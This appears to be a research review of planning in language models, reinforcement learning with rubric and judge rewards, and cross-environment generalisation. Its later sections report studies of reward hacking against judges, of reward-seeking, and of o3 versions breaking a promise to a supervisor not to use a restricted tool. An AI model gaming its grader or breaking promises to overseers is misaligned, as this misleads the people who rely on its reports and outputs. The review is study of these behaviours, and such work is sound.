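The researchers broke the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that tend to occur with a particular concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, which suggests that the model had been writing towards its ending.

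They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. In the example where they varied the position, the intervention worked only at the line break. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) then looked for the same behaviour in 23 models that anyone can download, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between lines that called for one rhyme and lines that called for another, then added it to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally produced the original one. The middle of the second line often changed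 too. In one case, "where true joy will sing" became "bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues' conclusion that this kind of planning is universal may be too strong, because in most models the intervention worked only on the last word of the first line. Changing the model's representation of that word may simply change what it has to rhyme with, and the model could look back at the word when it writes the rhyme.

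In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) copied internal activity from one couplet into another to test whether language models plan their rhymes. In larger models, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. But replacing the activity there changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it did so 63% of the time at the best layer. In the others, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the effect was close to zero. These models contained information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't rely on it, so a probe alone would have wrongly suggested that they did.

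Hanna and Ameisen also require that a plan shape the words leading up to its goal. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to expect "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. Suppressing the features for the expected noun made "an" less likely.

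When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme in couplets, the final word often changed, but the words before it didn't make the new rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues, however, found that the words leading up to a rhyme favoured it, even in small models. They removed the first line before asking the model to supply the ending again. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the model, which may have hidden a small effect. Either way, the evidence is for planning over a phrase or a line. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break.

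### Classical planning benchmarks

Planning researchers usually use the word "planning" for tasks more demanding than finding a rhyme. In Blocksworld, a standard test, a program must rearrange stacks of blocks into a required pattern by moving one block at a time. Each action has an exactly specified effect, and another program can check the plan.

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argued from such tests that language models can't plan. In 2023, the group found that GPT-4 produced correct plans for only about 12% of problems on average across several domains. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues added the theoretical argument, which Maar and colleagues quote, that a system that takes constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". A hard planning problem can require far more computation than an easy one, but a model uses the same amount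 for each token.

Later that year, the group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before answering. It solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems. It solved 52.8% when the group replaced the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, which leaves the logic unchanged. No earlier language model had solved more than about 5% of that version. On larger problems that required at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only about 24%.

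In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested newer language models on problems from a recent international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, an established planning program. All the language models did worse when the researchers disguised the names in the problems, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies. The claim that language models can't solve these problems is therefore out of date, though the effect of the names suggests that the models tested still relied partly on familiar wording.

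The constant-time argument doesn't apply in the same way to a model that reasons at length. Each token still takes a fixed amount of computation, but the model can write thousands of tokens before it commits to a plan. In the star graph, a model that first wrote out the path backwards from the goal would need only a simple lookup at each step. Reinforcement learning can encourage this, because a reward for the final answer doesn't restrict what the model writes before it. The pacing Sokoban agent similarly learned to take extra steps before a move it couldn't undo.

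Hanna and Ameisen suggest another way reinforcement learning might help. Under teacher forcing, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still sees the correct "an" when it predicts the next word, so poor planning does it little harm. A model trained on its own output has to continue from its mistake and may receive a lower reward as a result. They didn't test this. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in the corresponding base models, but instruction tuning can combine worked examples with reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The base models also showed some planning, so next-word prediction alone can produce a little of it.

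The benchmark results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because GPT-4, o1-preview and GPT-5 differ in data, size and time spent on each answer as well as in how much reinforcement learning they received. The Sokoban network is better evidence of that effect, since it learned everything through reinforcement learning, but its goal never changed. In Blocksworld the goal changes from one problem to the next, but each problem specifies the exact arrangement the model has to reach.

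## Training on tasks that no program can check

A program can check a Blocksworld plan, but not medical advice, a short story or a plan for running a household. To use reinforcement learning on tasks like these, developers usually get the reward from another model.

### Learning from a checker

With a verifiable reward, training usually aims to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

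Here $x$ is a question and $y$ is an answer written by the model $\pi_\theta$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the program accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, normally its version from before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

A common way to pursue this objective is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets an *advantage*, which measures how its reward compares with the group's average:

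$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes every token of the first and fourth answers more likely and every token of the other two less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. It doesn't identify which step of a wrong answer was the mistake. If only the first answer had scored 1, its advantage would have been 1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect.

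If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of this as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that one answer succeeds and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. For a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, the probability is 66% with four answers and 43% with eight.

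### What can replace the checker

The older substitute is a *reward model* trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a network learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores, so a lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. The network can then score new answers during GRPO. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, object that this takes a large number of comparisons and that the network often learns to reward superficial features.

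A developer can avoid collecting comparisons by asking an existing language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10. According to *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026), such ratings are inconsistent and tend to favour long, fluent answers.

*Rubric rewards* split the judgement into smaller questions. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe a general move in this direction, partly because verifiable rewards had worked so well in mathematics and coding and couldn't be extended to open-ended tasks. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

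$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the case of a patient with severe acidosis who needs sodium bicarbonate. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending 150 units), three important ones, one optional one, and one pitfall to avoid (leaving out the risks). In one version of the method, each criterion in these categories has a weight of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.9 respectively, so the weights in this rubric total 5.3. Suppose an answer applies the formula, shows its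 working, uses the patient's data and then recommends all 780 units at once. It meets one essential and two important criteria, so it scores 2.4/5.3, or about 0.45.

Partial scores like this help learning because four unsuccessful answers will rarely tie. But here the model gets nearly half marks for recommending five times the cautious dose, while an answer of "I don't know" would get nothing.

The last option is to compare each answer with a good existing one. A judge can make the comparison, but Jiang and colleagues use simple programs. They extract keywords from the reference answer, measure how many appear in the same order in the new answer, and check its length and format. If the reference contains "fever, rest, fluids, doctor" and the answer contains "fever, fluids, doctor", the keyword score is 3/4. This method takes little compute and scores consistently, but it can credit an answer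 that gives the opposite advice, since "there is no need to see a doctor" also contains "doctor".

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward averaged 39.8 on five benchmarks, compared with 37.3 using a preference-trained reward model and 37.2 using rubrics judged by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini had also written the reference answers, and a related model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded at least one of the benchmarks. The similarity between these models can't explain the whole gain, because the method still led by about four points on the benchmark that a program grades. However, that benchmark tests formatting rules much like the ones in the training reward.

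### Who graded the gains

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards in medicine and science, with about 20,000 questions in each. Language models wrote a rubric for each question, based on a reference answer. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their most successful version, the judge used the whole rubric to give each answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Compared with training on ratings without a rubric, this improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

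In a further experiment, they trained on some of the HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

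The 31% gain on HealthBench may be inflated because GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the test answers. A model that had learned this grader's biases would have scored higher on the test as a result. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice with known answers, so the 7% gain there is more trustworthy, though choosing the right option is very different from giving good advice.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found that when they trained a model to write stories using a single criterion, its score on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of its stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion has half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest, so when the third is added, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. During training, a frozen copy of the original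 model compares each story with the others in its group, and the reward is the share of comparisons that the story wins. They used a different grader for testing.

Three professional annotators then compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On a separate benchmark, three outside models also preferred the trained model, from 59% of the time for Claude 4.5 Opus to 69% for GPT-5.2. But when Claude marked the stories against a rubric, the trained model scored 40.0, slightly below the original's 40.8. The human annotators didn't compare the curriculum with a fixed rubric, so the evidence that it works better comes from model judges. GPT-5.2 preferred the curriculum-trained model to the original 73.9% of the time, and preferred a model trained on a fixed rubric to the original 57.5% of the time.

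Other researchers have tried to improve the criteria themselves. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written training data, argue that experts notice intentions that a literal rubric misses. For example, someone who fluently summarises a Spanish economics article and asks for help with their Spanish doesn't want a beginner's vocabulary list. Their experts also test each criterion on the judge, then edit a sample answer to change the correct verdict and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion asked for a poem without alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration until the expert defined the term more precisely.

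After a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 1,000 such prompts, the share of criteria it met on held-out prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points. The model also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside benchmarks, but both use rubrics, so we can't tell whether a reader without a rubric would have preferred the answers. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a much smaller run with expert-written criteria. The score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined, with the largest gains in style, phrasing and format. On a benchmark that a program grades, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

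Bansal and colleagues provide firmer evidence that a little expert judgement can help. They trained a model to rewrite search queries, using a reward that combined a measure of search success with a rubric based on experts' explanations of about 100 examples. About 44% of groups of rewrites contained differences in reward that the model could learn from, compared with only 6.5% under a pass/fail reward. The trained model's queries found a passage with the answer in the top three results 74.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% after pass/fail training and 71.9% without rewriting. A program could grade this test because the questions had known answers, which makes the result more reliable but less informative about tasks that no program can check.

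### How training finds a grader's errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

At first, a model can raise its score by writing better answers. As that gets harder, exploiting the judge's bias may become the easiest way to keep raising it. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to any answer that opens with a summary. Those answers then get higher advantages, so GRPO makes opening summaries more common whether or not they help the reader. Similarly, a latent planner's search tends to find plans that its model scores too highly. Programs that check answers can have loopholes too, but a judge has to interpret ordinary language and can go wrong in many more ways.

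In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that when a model is trained for long enough against a preference-based reward model, the score from that reward model keeps rising while the score from a better one peaks and falls. Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same with rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. In medicine, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak. If Claude were consistently too strict, its scores would be lower throughout, but that wouldn't explain why they fell while GPT-4o-mini's were still rising.

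As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always earns reward. This raised Claude's late-training scores by up to 7 points in science, but those scores still fell at least 16 points from their peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubrics before training begins.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated errors by the judge from faults in the rubric. The team, which included Gunjal and two co-authors from "Rubrics as Rewards", trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results. Every 25 steps, the team counted the criteria that the model had just begun to get credit for but that the whole panel judged unmet.

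| Judge used in training | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judges often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or was merely on the right topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many. These results are another reason to doubt the 31% gain on HealthBench, where GPT-4o-mini was also the judge.

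In medicine, training with a stronger judge still produced answers that the panel models rated better by the rubric but worse without it. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when not given it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

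About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer. These are much easier to list than all the ways an answer could be misleading or bloated, so a model can score higher by adding material. Gunjal and colleagues had found that removing the pitfall criteria didn't change their results, perhaps because the models that wrote those criteria hadn't anticipated the right mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they didn't test this explanation directly, that they trained each version only once, and that their panel also consisted of models.

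### Models that aim at the grader

A model trained this way may have learned a few habits that its judge rewards. It may also have learned, more generally, to work out what any grader rewards and produce it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

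The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, avoided this problem by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a certain coding style and users who preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. If the first copy used the style 70% of the time and the second used it 30% of the time, the gap in the grader's favour would be 40 points. The gap would be negative if the copies favoured the style they believed users preferred.

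They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more. The results changed much less from version to version when the conflict in the documents was between users and the company's leadership, with no grader involved.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), also reports a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool it needs to finish its task. An early version of the model broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

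The trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Both sets of documents also made the early version more honest, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much. None of these versions had received safety training, so we can't tell from the figures how often the released o3 would break a promise.

Even so, the experiment matters for tasks without a checker. If a model chooses its actions based on what the grader rewards, a flawed grader will lead it towards answers that only look right. Højmark and colleagues point out that when there is no grader, nothing ties the model's behaviour to what its developers intended. Better checking wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a reward-seeking model can get full marks from a perfect grader.

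### When judging is easier than doing

The case for learned graders is that it's often easier to recognise good work than to produce it. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having a model write several stories and compare every pair to choose the best. GPT-5.2 then judged the chosen stories to be better than single attempts. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. Their curriculum also worked better on larger models, with win rates over the untrained versions rising from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. If judging keeps improving with scale, graders may be able to keep up with the models they train. Mahmoud and colleagues' results also suggest this, since the stronger judge was much harder to exploit.

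A model may be able to produce its own reference answers. Jayalath and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model combine several of the model's attempts into one answer. In mathematics, the combined answer was sometimes correct when every attempt was wrong. For medical questions, the frozen copy wrote a rubric from the combined answer, and a separate judge used that rubric to score the attempts.

But a better judge can still use a bad rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did. The story experiment also used GPT-5.2's opinion as the measure of quality, so it doesn't show that the model could recognise anything GPT-5.2 would miss. Readers can judge a story from the text alone, but a household whose budget looked sensible to every reader in January can still run out of money in March. For long tasks, Motwani and colleagues suggest judging each stage separately and adding criteria as the task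 gets longer, but they haven't tested this.

### An approximate specification

A rubric approximately specifies a task that was previously unspecified, but a person or a model still has to choose the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found that a single generic list for all questions worked worse than a list for each question, which suggests that a new task needs new criteria. Motwani and colleagues got the opposite result with 13 general criteria for medical conversations. Their model improved on HealthBench by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% for one trained on question-specific rubrics. However, they had based the 13 criteria on HealthBench's own marking rubrics, so they knew in outline what the test would reward.

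To train a household planner with reinforcement learning, a developer would have to list the signs of a well-run household, such as paid bills, clean rooms and a full fridge, and the planner would learn to produce those signs. Even if a perfect reward function exists, the list would be a rough substitute for it, and any omissions would matter more the harder the developer trained the planner.

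## Whether skills learned by reinforcement learning carry over to other tasks

Developers can't write a rubric for every job a household planner will face, so practice on some jobs has to help with others. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's website, the leading AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of environments, will produce general skills such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

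*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a change of task from a change of environment. For an agent that has practised short shopping errands, a harder errand in the same shop changes only the task, while searching a library catalogue with similar commands also changes the environment. Fixing a bug in a computer program changes the kind of work as well, and success with harder errands is little reason to expect success with bugs.

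### Harder tasks in a familiar environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text environments (*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, 2026). The agents shopped on a website (WebShop), answered questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafted Minecraft items (TextCraft), did household chores (ALFWorld) or moved around a grid (BabyAI). The team classed tasks as easy or hard by how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them. The table gives that model's scores on the hard tasks.

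| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks produced 64–94% as much improvement as training on hard ones. Some of this improvement probably came from familiarity with the environment. A task counted as hard if the untrained model tended to fail it, and a model that hasn't learned which commands work will fail many tasks that need little planning. The Sokoban network was tested more strictly, on boards larger than those it had trained on, and it solved far fewer puzzles there.

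### New environments

Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by an average of 41 points in the environment it was trained in, but by an average of only 3.4 points in the other four. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 combinations of training environment and unfamiliar test environment, and fell in the other five.

The largest gain came from training on SearchQA, which raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained agent had typed the shopper's whole request into the search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

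Training on more environments was a more dependable remedy. A model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 from training on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score barely changed. Training on all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on them together. These results show that a model can retain many skills it has practised, but not how it will do in an environment it has never seen.

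Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got worse results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it for 150 steps in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, a one-box version of Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. These are the success rates for a model that had first received a warm-up on worked examples:

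| Training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% (practised) | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% (practised) | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% (practised) | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% (practised) |

All 12 scores fell in environments not used for training. Training on Sokoban lowered the SciWorld score by five percentage points, while training on ALFWorld lowered it by eight. The paper highlights Sokoban's smaller drop because Sokoban is an abstract puzzle, whereas ALFWorld's household chores look much more like SciWorld's laboratory work.

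Even that advantage may reflect how much the model had learned, since more learning could mean more forgetting. Its success rate had risen by 61 points on ALFWorld but only 36 on Sokoban. When Liu and colleagues doubled the Sokoban training, the gain on Sokoban reached 68 points and the SciWorld score dropped to 9.7%, about the same as after ALFWorld training. On WebShop, the longer-trained model still scored clearly higher than the ALFWorld-trained model, at 36.9% against 30.5%.

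Some effects went in opposite directions in the two teams' experiments. Training on ALFWorld raised WebShop scores for both of Xi's models but lowered them for Liu's. Two differences between the models could explain this. Liu's had already trained on WebShop material, so they had more to forget, and they came from a different model family. Neither team ran the comparison that would separate these explanations.

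### Rich states, reasoning and warm-up

Liu and colleagues suggest that training in an environment preserves other skills better when the environment's states contain a lot of information and its tasks need long plans. They measured information by the average number of characters in a state, which was 3,114 for Sokoban and 1,572 for ALFWorld. They measured plan length by the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failure as 50 steps. Sokoban averaged 44.0 steps, SciWorld 43.5, ALFWorld 42.0 and WebShop 33.9. The evidence about long plans is weak because it comes from only four environments, three of which had averages within two steps of each other.

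The evidence about rich states is better because the team changed them deliberately. In half the practice runs, they added irrelevant text, such as a description of a monitor showing a shopping page in an ALFWorld room, and kept the goals and rewards the same. This improved 11 of the 15 scores in environments the model hadn't practised in, presumably because it had to learn to pick out what mattered. But only one of the 15 ended above its level before reinforcement learning, so the extra text mostly made the declines smaller.

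Explicit reasoning had a larger effect. After training on ALFWorld, the warmed-up model succeeded at 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it reasoned step by step and 1.0% when it gave actions directly. Its ALFWorld scores were much closer, at 82.5% and 73.2%. A model can evidently do well in one environment with habits that are useless in another. But Liu and colleagues switched reasoning off in testing as well as in training, so some of the WebShop drop may come from having to act without reasoning in an unfamiliar environment. Sokoban was often an exception, with better scores when the model didn't reason.

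The warm-up reduced the loss of skill on a task it covered, but not on one it left out. It included examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld but not from Sokoban. After reinforcement learning on Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without the warm-up and from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. After reinforcement learning on WebShop, the Sokoban score was almost unchanged without the warm-up but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. A developer who knows roughly where an agent will work can include examples from those environments in the warm-up, but the developer of a general planner doesn't know which environments to include.

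### From office work to software

The most encouraging result comes from a much larger model trained on much more varied tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks in 27 categories. The tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, file systems and web browsers, but not software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30–40 rounds of tool use, and programs graded the final result against several criteria.

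| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | the same kind of work | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | serving a customer with tools | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | calling software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | resolving problems in code repositories | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | difficult command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% |

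The trained model scored slightly lower on two of BFCL-V4's categories and had no other losses. Toolathlon is a weak test of transfer because the training environment reused some of its tools. The software results are stronger evidence because the work was different, and the way the model worked also changed. Across 731 SWE-Bench Pro problems, the share of attempts that included a formal test of the code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of added lines fell from 416 to 112. In an office task, the original model calculated a conversion rate as clicks divided by store views and got more than 100%. The trained model worked out the order of events and divided store views by clicks. Mehta and colleagues see the same habits in both kinds of work, such as checking the local situation before acting and verifying that the job is done.

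Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement. The original model solved so few of the office tasks that the team first trained it on 3,000 good attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and it could have picked up the habit of testing from those. The team didn't measure the two stages separately, and they ran the procedure only once. The reward also gave unsuccessful attempts up to 0.40 for effort, such as making six tool calls and finishing normally. A model that keeps trying will sometimes succeed, so this may explain part of the gain in Toolathlon's office category, where the score rose from zero to 16.5% in an earlier evaluation.

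### Subjects the model has already read about

Qwen3.5 had almost certainly been trained on a great deal of code before it was trained on office work, so better working habits could help it use knowledge it already had. In 2025, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found evidence of this pattern when they applied reinforcement learning to 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Training on other subjects readily improved performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, but performance on logic puzzles, simulation and tables improved much less without direct training.

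Cheng's team didn't vary the pretraining text, so the explanation is an inference. Another possible explanation is that mathematics, code and science call for similar reasoning, so training in one helps with the others. Another 2025 study, by Chuxuan Hu and colleagues, found that gains from reinforcement learning carried over inconsistently and could vanish in subjects with different patterns of reasoning. Under either explanation, training would help a planner least with problems unlike anything in its pretraining text or its reinforcement learning tasks.

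### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If transfer depends on what a model has already learned, reinforcement learning might only train it to apply that knowledge more reliably. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem with a success rate of $p$ per attempt, the chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$.

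Suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100 and no chance of solving the other 20. After training, it has an 80% chance of solving each of 60 problems and no chance of solving the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the original model solves 4 on average and the trained model solves 48. With 128 attempts per problem, the original solves nearly all of its 80 and the trained model solves 60. Training has made the model far more useful when it gets one attempt, but has reduced the range of problems it can solve at all.

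In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat the original models when each had one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The original models could usually already produce the correct reasoning in the trained models' answers. That year, Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random and still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Random rewards generally didn't work on other model families.

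Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills. Researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains tended to be largest where the original was weakest, while on some mathematics tests the range of solvable problems shrank, as in Yue's study. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to combine two of them, such as doubling each letter of "ab" and reversing the result to get "bbaa". The model could then combine more than two operations, and the skill carried over to a different task once the model knew that task's basic operations. Training it to imitate correct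 answers didn't have this effect.

These results are compatible if reinforcement learning builds new abilities from old ones but works only when the model already succeeds occasionally. In Liu's study, the original Llama model almost never succeeded at SciWorld, even after extensive reinforcement learning. After demonstrations had raised its success rate to 18.0%, reinforcement learning raised it to 38.2%. Mehta's team needed Kimi's examples for the same reason.

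The two sides of the dispute also disagree less about long plans than they seem to. If a 50-step plan fails whenever one step fails, raising a model's success rate per step from 80% to 99% raises the plan's chance of success from almost zero to about 60%. The model can then carry out plans that it couldn't before, even if, as one side could argue, it has only become more reliable at steps it already knew. Most of these experiments used small open models, so they don't set a limit on what much longer training can add to larger ones.

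### Why varied training may also spread reward-seeking

The successes so far are a reason to train on more varied tasks, but variety may also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as checking one's work or seeking reward.

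Varied training can favor strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training. In a single environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 1,000 times. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick can be reinforced at most ten times, but a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* studies a toy model of this competition. It finds that reward-seeking, a strategy of this general kind, can win even if it is very rare at first, but the rarer it is, the more varied the training must be.

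A separate framework gives an exact formula for such changes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer shows a trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in how common the trait is, $\Delta T$, is then the covariance of the two:

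$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

In a simple example, a model has four equally likely answers, two right and two wrong, and a reinforcement learning update multiplies the probability of each right answer by 1.4 and of each wrong one by 0.6. If both right answers show a trait and neither wrong one does, the trait's frequency rises from 50% to 70%. If one right and one wrong answer show it, its frequency stays at 50%. The update can't make a trait more common if no answer shows it, which fits the difficulty of starting reinforcement learning on SciWorld without demonstrations.

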